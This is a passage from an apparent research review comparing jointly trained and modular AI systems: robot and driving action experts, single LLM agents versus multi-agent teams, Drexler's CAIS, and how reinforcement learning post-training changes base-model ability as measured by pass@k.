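| Expert pretrained? | Gradient into backbone | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Flowing | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| No | Stopped | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Yes | Stopped | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Yes | Flowing | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

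After expert pretraining, full joint training performed best in three of the four settings. Xu and colleagues conclude that stopping the gradient is unnecessary if the expert starts with sensible weights. Their result may be compatible with that of Driess and colleagues if the corrections an expert sends to the backbone are misleading before the expert is trained and useful afterwards.

The table supports this only in part. Averaged over the four settings, expert pretraining added 22 points when the gradient reached the backbone and 23.5 when it was stopped. Letting the gradient through added 4 points without expert pretraining and 2.5 with it. So the order of training mattered a great deal, but it did not turn joint training from harmful to helpful. The comparison also differs from Driess and colleagues' because the models in the table had no action tokens or general image-and-text data,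 so stopping the gradient effectively froze the backbone.

Surprisingly, the frozen backbone in the third row reached 62 per cent on unseen objects in unseen surroundings, the best result in that column, while the one tested by Driess and colleagues scored 0 per cent. But its task, picking and placing, was easier than their shirt folding, and the models had different backbones and experts. The expert's design can make a large difference. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) found that a frozen backbone was almost unusable with a small action network and better, though still limited, with a stronger one.

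Joint training had a clearer advantage on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that either moves the objects around or changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. These are averages of the success rates that Xu and colleagues report for its four groups of tasks:

| Model | Objects moved | New target object |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, gradient stopped | 21% | 1% |
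| APT, backbone not fine-tuned | 20% | 18% |
| APT, trained jointly | 27% | 28% |

The new-target test comes closest to measuring compositional generalisation, because the object and the scene are familiar but the request is new. Joint training raised success substantially, from 18 to 28 per cent, but the robot still failed most of the time.

On real robots, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts with unseen objects, against 36 of 80 for π0.5. Xu and colleagues also tested two familiar tasks, storing items in a box and placing an object on a plate. Both models did each task well on its own. When a single instruction combined the two, π0.5 nearly always failed, often by trying to put everything in the box, while APT still did well. These tests support the APT recipe as a whole, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit joint training in particular.

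In *SCAP*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) think the first stage of APT carries a risk of its own. An instruction such as "pick up the cup that is the same colour as the plate" requires the model to use words and pictures together, and an expert trained on pictures alone gets no practice at this. They use a small mathematical model to show that such training can permanently shut a connection that combines the two. In their model, information passes through a gate equal to max(u, 0). Training on pictures alone pushes u below zero, so the gate outputs zero, and later training does not reopen it. Because they designed the model to allow this, it does not show how often real networks behave this way.

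Lin and colleagues' alternative hides a random 30 per cent of both picture and word tokens during the expert's pretraining. On two sets of simulated tasks, this beat pretraining on pictures alone by 6.3 and 11.2 points. In the second stage, training jointly instead of freezing the backbone raised success from 53.0 to 56.5 per cent on one set of tasks and from 53.6 to 58.6 per cent on the other. As in the picking and placing tests, joint training helped once the expert had been prepared, but the model with a frozen backbone did nearly as well.

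Joint training also takes more time and memory. In *When to Switch* (2026), updating the backbone along with the expert raised average success from 33.0 to 38.9 per cent, but training took 96 hours instead of 36 and used more than twice the memory. Some developers compromise by freezing parts of the model for some of the training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes the image encoder and the lower half of the language layers during robot pretraining, then unfreezes everything for the final task. *Z-1* (2026) trains only the expert during reinforcement learning unless the robot seems to be failing because it misreads the scene.

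### The same choice in a simulated car

In a modular driving system, one component finds vehicles and lanes, another predicts how the vehicles will move, and a third plans a route around them. Engineers can inspect what passes between the components, but if the first one fails to report a cyclist's hand signal, the planner can't take it into account. An end-to-end system learns to turn camera images into a planned path, with all its parts trained on the driving task itself. There are also many hybrids, which have recognisable components but let gradients pass between them.

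Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) used a hybrid of this sort in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* to separate causes that earlier studies had mixed together. Their model has a 2-billion-parameter image-and-text backbone, which writes a short explanation of what the car should do. An action expert then produces 64 pairs of acceleration and steering values covering the next 6.4 seconds. Hancock and colleagues varied whether the expert's gradient reached the backbone, whether the backbone also learned to predict action tokens, and which part trained first. In every case, about half of the joint training data was general image-and-text material.

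They let each version drive through 827 simulated scenes, five times each. "Failures" in the table are runs in which the car left the road or caused a collision:

| Trained first | Action tokens | Route progress, gradient stopped | Route progress, gradient flowing | Failures, gradient stopped | Failures, gradient flowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | 60.0% | 70.3% | 24.8% | 22.6% |
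| Backbone | Yes | 64.8% | 64.6% | 20.3% | 28.2% |
| Expert | Yes | 59.7% | 62.5% | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Neither | No | 42.5% | 60.1% | 49.1% | 31.1% |
| Backbone | No | 55.5% | 58.7% | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| Expert | No | 53.8% | 60.4% | 42.9% | 32.1% |

The car got furthest when both parts trained together from the start and the expert's gradient reached the backbone. This doesn't fit well with the idea that an untrained expert's gradients are the main problem. Letting the gradient through helped most when neither part had trained first, and less after expert pretraining. But the schedules were not perfectly matched, because the backbone received 200,000 updates instead of 300,000 with expert pretraining, and both staged schedules gave the parts less time to adapt to each other.

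A better explanation is that the backbone needs a training signal about driving, from either the action tokens or the expert's gradient, and that general image-and-text data limits the damage to its existing knowledge. Without action tokens, stopping the gradient removed the only direct signal about future movements, and performance was worst in exactly those cases. This also fits the results of Driess and colleagues, whose frozen backbone received neither signal. It helps explain why the robot model in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) could let the gradient through while relying on action tokens and image-and-text data.

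The most direct evidence on generalisation comes from recorded drives. Hancock and colleagues compared the planned path with the one the car took in 1,434 ordinary examples and 273 unusual ones. For models trained together from the start without action tokens, letting the gradient through reduced the average error by about 26 per cent on ordinary drives and 24 per cent on unusual ones. With action tokens, it made little difference on either. Joint training therefore improved driving in general, with no sign of a special advantage in unfamiliar situations.

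The version with the fewest failures had its backbone trained first, its gradient stopped and action tokens included. It covered slightly less distance per run than the version that got furthest, 129 metres against 140, so both had about 1.6 failures per kilometre. Letting the gradient through in the version with the fewest failures left progress unchanged but raised failures from 20.3 to 28.2 per cent.

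Hancock and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models that control a simulated robot arm. In one model, letting the gradient through raised task progress from 19.5 to 30.7 per cent with action tokens, and from 10.3 to 32.9 per cent without them. The second model showed the same pattern. But a published version of π0.5 had reached 40.0 per cent on these tasks with its gradient stopped. It had been pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, while the new models learned mainly from a dataset of 350 hours. The two evaluations were not identical, but the gap suggests that more data can matter more than whether the gradient is stopped. All these results come from simulation, and each version was trained only once.

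### Why fleets on public roads cannot settle it

Commercial fleets don't cleanly test joint training, because the companies differ in much more than how they train their networks. Waymo built its driverless service around lidar, radar and cameras, with detailed maps of selected areas. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, and its driver-assistance system requires a person at the wheel who is ready to take over. Wayve has promoted end-to-end learning that does not depend on detailed maps. A difference in crash rates could come from any of these choices, or from the weather and traffic where each company operates.

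Supervision alone can make a less reliable driving system crash less often than a more reliable one. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its human driver catches 99 out of 100. It will crash once every million miles. A driverless system that makes such a mistake every 500,000 miles will crash twice as often, although its software is fifty times more reliable. Counting the driver's interventions would help compare the software, but drivers intervene for many reasons, including caution.

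The companies also don't divide neatly into end-to-end and modular camps. Waymo's researchers developed EMMA, an end-to-end model that outputs the car's future path as text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 generates reasoning as text and plans with an action expert, but its training stops the expert's gradient before it reaches the backbone. A fair road test would compare two versions of the same software, one trained jointly and one in parts, in otherwise identical cars driven through the same places under the same supervision.

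### Whether the parts have to learn together

Robot models do much worse when developers train every part together from the beginning than when they start from a pretrained backbone. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared models that had pretrained backbones with the same designs trained on robot data from random weights. The models trained from random weights fell far behind on both benchmarks and at every size. They also lacked the images and text used to pretrain the backbones, so the comparison mainly shows the value of broad data. But developers can get that benefit only because a backbone trained for one purpose remains useful when they attach it to something else.

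The breadth of robot data also matters. Kadam and Parsa report that π0.5 depended on data from other robots and places to work in unseen homes, while web data mainly helped it with objects missing from the robot data. This agrees with the small experiments, in which covering more combinations helped more than adding examples of the same combinations.

A robot can work without joint training between the part that understands the instruction and the parts that move the arm. Xu and colleagues included CaP-X in their LIBERO-PRO tests of unfamiliar tasks. CaP-X uses a language model to write a short program that calls on separately learned robot skills. It averaged 18 per cent over the six groups of tests for which they give its results, against 13 for π0.5, a well-known robot model, and 33 for the jointly trained APT.

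## One model against a system of models

CaP-X, with its separately learned robot skills, is a small example of what Drexler (2019) called Comprehensive AI Services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that very advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent that can do everything. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a book or proving a theorem, and some would develop new services. Critics replied that a single agent would perform better, and since then researchers have often compared teams of language models with single ones.

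### Drexler's forecast and how it fared

Drexler accepted that end-to-end training was powerful but expected its reach to be limited. Networks at the time had trouble transferring what they learned even between similar games, so he saw little reason to train one undifferentiated system to drive, converse and do AI research. He also thought separate components would cope better with unusual events. A system that learns only from roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, while a component that models human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds.

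The example is a good argument for broad data but a weaker one for separate components. A single network trained on both roads and playgrounds has the same advantage, and Eric Jang recommended roughly this approach two years later.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, recalled that he and many others repeatedly objected that end-to-end training tends to improve performance, so one agent should outperform a collection of services. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agreed with Drexler that services would surpass people in many ways before any single system did. But he expected the services to come to resemble a single goal-directed agent, and doubted that Drexler's model would still hold once AI became truly dangerous.

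Part of this dispute is about what counts as one agent. Shah imagined one service that spends an hour making a plan and another that carries out the plan's next step. Together they could handle a very wide range of tasks, although nobody had trained the pair towards a single final goal. Such a system would look like one agent from the outside even though it was made of separate services, so Drexler and Ngo could both be right about it.

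Current systems look rather like the one Drexler described. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a language model surrounded by software for searching files, editing them and running commands. It can also hand work to sub-agents, each with its own instructions, permissions and working context. But Drexler expected the components to differ in what they had learned, whereas sub-agents can share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions and tools. General language models now converse, write programs and help with AI research, which is much closer to what his critics expected. Driving systems still mostly use specialised models, though many of these now start from a general image-and-text model.

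### Five copies of GPT-3.5

Du and Kaelbling cite an early result in which five instances of GPT-3.5 working together scored 58.0 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A single instance of GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 55.0 per cent. The error margins overlapped, so the result doesn't establish that the group was better, and both models are now long out of date.

Even a clear win would have been weak evidence against monolithic models, because the team was five copies of one monolithic model. Running a model five times provides more computation and more chances to get the answer right. If a model solves a problem on 60 per cent of independent attempts, a majority vote among five attempts is right at least 68 per cent of the time, although the model has learned nothing new. Real attempts are less independent than that, but the example shows how a team of copies can gain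 several points from repeated attempts alone.

Five copies of GPT-3.5 also have none of the structure that supports the theoretical arguments Du and Kaelbling made for composition and Liao and colleagues made for routed specialists.

### Giving both sides the same computation

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single models with teams on questions that require several facts in sequence. They capped the number of tokens each system could spend on reasoning, and a team had to divide its allowance among its members. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took one step each, and another agent combined their findings. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other. These are average accuracies for four models on two sets of questions:

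| Token limit | Single model | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led the single model only at the lowest token limit, where neither approach produced much useful reasoning. At the highest limit, debate almost matched the single model, although with Gemini 2.5 Pro it did better than the single model on the harder set of questions. The limits were maximums, so the systems could use different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone wrote only about half as much visible reasoning as the sequential team but answered more questions correctly.

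Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason for this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Writing a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

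The inequality assumes an ideal reader, but real models are not ideal. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single model. The inequality also assumes that one agent starts with all the information, so the comparison does not apply when several agents search different places and together find more than would fit in one agent's context.

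The two approaches also failed on different questions. Of 1,175 hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly under both approaches, 124 only when working alone, and 72 only as a sequential team. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would therefore have scored 39 per cent, against 33 per cent for the single model, but both systems would have had to run.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied tasks in which agents have to act and respond to what happens. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models. Each team had the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total as the single agent. The table gives the change in average success relative to one agent:

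| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9 per cent for one agent to 63.1 per cent for a team with a central coordinator. The single agent searched news and company filings one after another, and its search was too narrow, while team members could search in parallel. In crafting, one agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and the best team only 34.6 per cent. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, then used much of its budget on messages between them. The small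 differences in software and command-line work mean little, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) point out that the statistical effect behind this threshold disappears under a stricter correction that Kim and colleagues also applied. Yang and Shi then tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. One agent talked to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy.

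Averaged over 12 pairings of model and company, the team scored 28 points lower than a single agent using the same model. In the two pairings where the rule predicted that the team would win, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the team's token limit in those two pairings, the team at best matched the single agent's score, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

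But this team was flawed. The agent that planned the work never saw the tool descriptions, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi acknowledge the flaw and built a fix, but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. In one pairing, replacing that model turned a tie into a ten-point win for the team.

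Teams of agents have done better at open-ended searches. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), groups of agents looked for conditions that strengthen an exotic electronic state. They outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools, partly because they could combine and extend each other's findings. Teams may have the same advantage in some mathematical work.

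The successful teams are still relevant to the claim about joint training. Their members exchanged text, so no gradient passed between them, and the teams improved greatly on the financial tasks without being trained together. A defender of joint training could fairly reply that each member was already a jointly trained model, but would then be conceding that the whole system didn't need end-to-end training.

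### Why teams lose

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of coordination on its own. They chose 32 tasks that a single model can usually solve, then gave half of the information to each of two copies, which had to talk to each other. The cost is

tax = score of one model with all the information − score of the pair

A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.45 as a pair has lost half of its success to coordination. The weakest of the 11 models lost about that much, and stronger models lost less. Spatial tasks were the hardest for every model. For example, one agent might count the rows of a map from the top while its partner counts from the bottom.

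Failed pairs often stated facts that neither agent had received, or failed to ask for information they lacked. They also tended to settle on an answer without combining both halves, and the second agent accepted it without redoing the work. Adding instructions against these four habits removed a substantial part of the loss. The experiment shows that models able to solve a problem can still fail when they have to solve it through conversation. It can't show whether teams are worthwhile overall, because the single model always had everything it needed.

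Failures of this kind are common in practical systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* identifies 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a breakdown in which about 42 per cent of failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37 per cent came from "misalignment" between agents, which here means that they worked from conflicting assumptions or did not pass on information, not that their behaviour was misaligned with people.

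*ToMAS* (2026) takes such findings to mean that the bottleneck is coordination rather than the underlying model's ability. The two are hard to separate because keeping track of what a partner knows is itself an ability, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that better models are better at it. This fits the scaling view, though stronger models may also need partners less.

In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures create rather than how often tasks fail.

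*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams of agents developed applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

### Training an agent on the whole task

Developers can also train an agent by rewarding it for the final result, instead of specifying how it should divide the work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a single model trained this way to search the web, read pages and run code. The company argues that hand-written workflows depend on a particular model and need frequent repairs as models and tools change. The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent, almost entirely through this training.

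That is strong evidence that the training helped, but Moonshot AI did not compare the agent with the same model in a good hand-written workflow. The agent also relied on separate software that discarded documents it no longer needed. A simple agent without such software could fill its context window within ten steps, while this one could continue for more than fifty.

*DeepResearcher* (2025) gives a better indication of whether the skill transfers. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching the live web. On Bamboogle, a set of questions from outside its training sources, the model scored 72.8 per cent, while a search agent that relied on prompting scored 53.6. Another agent, trained only on a local copy of Wikipedia, scored 65.6 when it was allowed to search the web. The new questions still had short factual answers, so this generalisation is fairly modest.

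Training can also make up for a model's smaller size. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) compared a small model trained by reinforcement learning with much larger models that relied on prompting. The small model had the best final result on 8 of 12 engineering tasks.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made the cleanest comparison by using the same models throughout. They tested three workflows. In the first, one agent wrote an answer and another could send it back for revision. The second combined three independent answers, and the third had a planner, three workers and an agent that wrote the final answer. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with separate add-on weights for each role in the trained workflows:

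| System | Maths, before training | Maths, after | Code, before training | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 25.9% | 49.9% | 12.6% | 19.4% |
| Writer and reviewer | 28.7% | 57.6% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Three answers combined | 31.2% | 50.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% |
| Planner and workers | 32.1% | 55.5% | 15.0% | 21.8% |

Training a single model on whole problems helped far more than putting the untrained model into any workflow. Training the workflows also raised their scores, and two of them clearly beat one response from the single trained model.

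Zeng and colleagues also trained a model alone and then placed it in every role of each workflow. This directly tests whether the parts of a composed system have to be trained together. In the second and third workflows, the separately trained model matched or outperformed the jointly trained team. Only the writer and reviewer benefited from joint training, and not in every test.

Much of that gain came from the reviewer learning to send back answers that had been cut off by a fixed length limit. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that did the same worked about as well as the trained reviewer. Letting a single model write a longer answer also removed most of the difference at those sizes.

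Joint training is difficult here because the reward depends only on the final answer. If one agent makes a mistake but the others still reach the right answer, training rewards the mistake too. According to Zeng and colleagues, Moonshot AI avoided this problem in its later model K2.5 by freezing the sub-agents and training only the agent that directs them. K2.5 therefore learns to coordinate agents without training all the parts together. It can create a team without a predefined workflow, which makes it up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, according to Kimi, the company's product site.

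### The software around the model

Gu argues that developers should give as much attention to the harness, the software around a model, as to the model itself. The harness controls what the model reads, stores its notes, connects it to tools and checks its actions. Gu cites SWE-agent, in which researchers made a model substantially better at repairing software by redesigning the commands it used, without changing the model. A benchmark score therefore measures a model combined with a particular harness, not the model alone.

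The example makes a good case that software matters, but not that it matters as much as the model. Gu explains conceptually how the components produce performance, but does not measure how much each contributes. Kim and colleagues found that success rose with the model's general ability under all five designs, including the single agent. Tran and Kiela found that newer Gemini models improved both single agents and sequential teams, without giving the teams a lasting advantage.

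Separating the model's contribution from the harness's requires testing several models with several harnesses. Suppose an old model scores 30 per cent with a simple harness and 45 with a better one, while a new model scores 50 and 60. The better harness adds 15 points to the old model's score and 10 to the new one's. The new model beats the old one by 20 points with the simple harness and by 15 with the better one. Comparing only the new model in the better harness with the old model in the simple one would show a gain of 30 points, but not how much of it came from the model and how much from the harness.

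Harness improvements also differ in what they contribute. A better file editor prevents editing mistakes and lets a model use programming skills it already has. A search engine supplies facts the model lacks, and Wang and colleagues argued that no change to the weights could supply them.

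## What post-training adds to a pretrained model

A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, has learned only to continue text. If a user types in a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, because the web contains many quizzes. After post-training, the model answers the question. Researchers disagree about what else post-training changes, especially whether it creates the ability to solve new problems or brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

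### Three methods and two purposes

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest post-training method. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, using the same loss as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons. People choose between pairs of the model's own answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The language model then trains to maximise

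average r − β × average of log [π(y|x) / q(y|x)]

Here q(y|x) is the probability that the model gave answer y to prompt x before this training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives now. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Suppose the model starts by giving answer A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The optimum is to give B 45 per cent of the time if β is 0.5, and 94 per cent if β is 0.2. In general, the solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

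Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic test, such as comparing a final number with the correct one. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model attempts each problem several times, and attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, they score +1.73 each and the other six score −0.58 each. Training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts fails all eight about 85 per cent of the time. *POPE* (2026) describes how training stalls on hard problems for this reason while the model keeps improving on easy ones.

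People call all of this alignment. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, for instance, divide the life of a language model into six stages and name the one after training "alignment". But post-training has two different purposes. Developers use RLHF mainly to get the behaviour they intend, and rewards for correct sums to get skill at sums. A model can gain either without the other. Evidence that practice at mathematics improves mathematics therefore says nothing about whether generalisation requires behavioural alignment. (Whether intended behaviour itself carries over to new situations is a separate question.)

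### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large model, LIMA, on only about a thousand carefully chosen examples and found that it answered requests well. They proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the form its answers should take. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues describe this as the view that fine-tuning is a "format teacher".

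Some later findings go further than the original. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) mentions work in which spurious rewards improved the model Qwen2.5-Math. Those rewards did not depend on correct answers, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model mathematics.

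*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that in short training runs, most of the improvement came from putting the answer inside the required tags. The study also picked out 29 school-level problems that a base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even under lenient marking, so longer training added something beyond format.

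The hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for brief post-training of a model that already knows the subject. Much of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math, whose pretraining concentrated on mathematics, so it already had considerable mathematical ability for post-training to bring out. The survey also describes work in which fine-tuning extended a model's abilities.

### How many attempts to allow

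Researchers usually test for hidden ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2 per cent, pass@1 is 2 per cent, but pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. In practice nobody knows p. Researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one:

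pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two correct attempts out of ten, this puts pass@5 at 78 per cent.

A model can improve at one attempt and get worse at a hundred. Here is an invented test with ten problems:

| | Success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% on all ten | 20% | almost 100% |
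| After training | 100% on six, 0% on four | 60% | 60% |

A user who wants one answer would prefer the post-trained model, while someone who can reliably check answers and has plenty of computing power would prefer the base model.

Pass@k has two weaknesses as a measure of latent ability. First, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. "Already there" therefore has to mean "there within some chosen number of attempts". Second, with many attempts a model can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time.

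### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

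They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps improved the model's performance as much on new problems as on the ones it was trained on. After that, it mostly improved on the training problems, and the range of other problems it could solve shrank somewhat.

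The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To account for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the working behind the rare correct answers to the rest. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

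Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind stays within the limits of the base model. Their own figures support a slightly weaker claim. Three of the six algorithms they compared slightly beat the base model on new problems at 256 attempts (two with 69.2 per cent and one with 69.7, against 69.1), and the trained programming model solved one problem in a published sample that its starting model never did. These differences are tiny, though, and the main pattern is clear. They also found that distillation, which means fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, does extend what a model can solve, raising success at every number of attempts.

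### Longer training and more attempts

Longer reinforcement learning may give a model abilities that shorter training does not. In 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL project reported that thousands of steps of reinforcement learning let a small model solve problems that it could not solve before this training, even with many attempts.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. The study then raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 has a 2 per cent chance of containing a success, while a batch of 512 has a 40 per cent chance. The model's mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and its programming score from 52.0 to 54.2, whereas continuing with 16 attempts left mathematics at 62.0. The plateau was therefore partly due to the training method.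 But the gains are small and were measured on single attempts, and they don't show whether the model could solve problems that its starting model could not.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing as many as 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Six of them had also worked on *BroRL*, so they had no obvious motive to disparage it. The later ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Luck accounts for some of this, since a model that solves a problem on average once in 4,096 attempts will never solve it in more than a third of runs of that length. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses.

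The results varied a lot by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised success on the first attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but both models reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28 per cent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had reached only 30 per cent and the starting model 40. On three other puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts Wu and colleagues allowed. Prolonged training can therefore extend what a model is able to solve, though in these tests the model lost more than it gained.

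*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) offers a good explanation for the losses. With eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of about one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't expand what the model is able to solve. It only makes the model favour the solutions it already finds most often, and its solutions to other problems become less varied too. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

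They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which makes the wrong answers less likely without rewarding any right ones. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Even ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. A falling total can therefore hide real gains. With a refined version of the method, pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks and ten points higher on the fourth, a difference of three problems out of thirty. These results are much stronger evidence that the losses are avoidable than that the gains are large.

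### Building new procedures out of old steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a grammar so that they would know exactly what pretraining had covered. Its rules replace a letter with a string, such as b with "dff", and a contraction turns the string back into the letter. They pretrained a transformer on random chains of single steps. Then they gave it long strings and rewarded it only for ending at the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that takes one step at a time doesn't fit within that limit.

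The pretrained model solved 14 of 80 held-out problems in 1,024 attempts, and none at the two highest levels of difficulty. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts, although its training had covered only the three lower levels. It had learned shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", which combines two rules (ae to c, then bc to a) in a move that never occurred in pretraining. Early in training, the model only became more reliable at single steps. The shortcuts spread later and eventually outnumbered the single steps.

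A comparison model trained only on its own successful attempts did worse. It also often took shortcuts, but many were invalid, and it copied the invalid ones whenever they appeared in a successful attempt. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discouraged moves that were more common in failed attempts.

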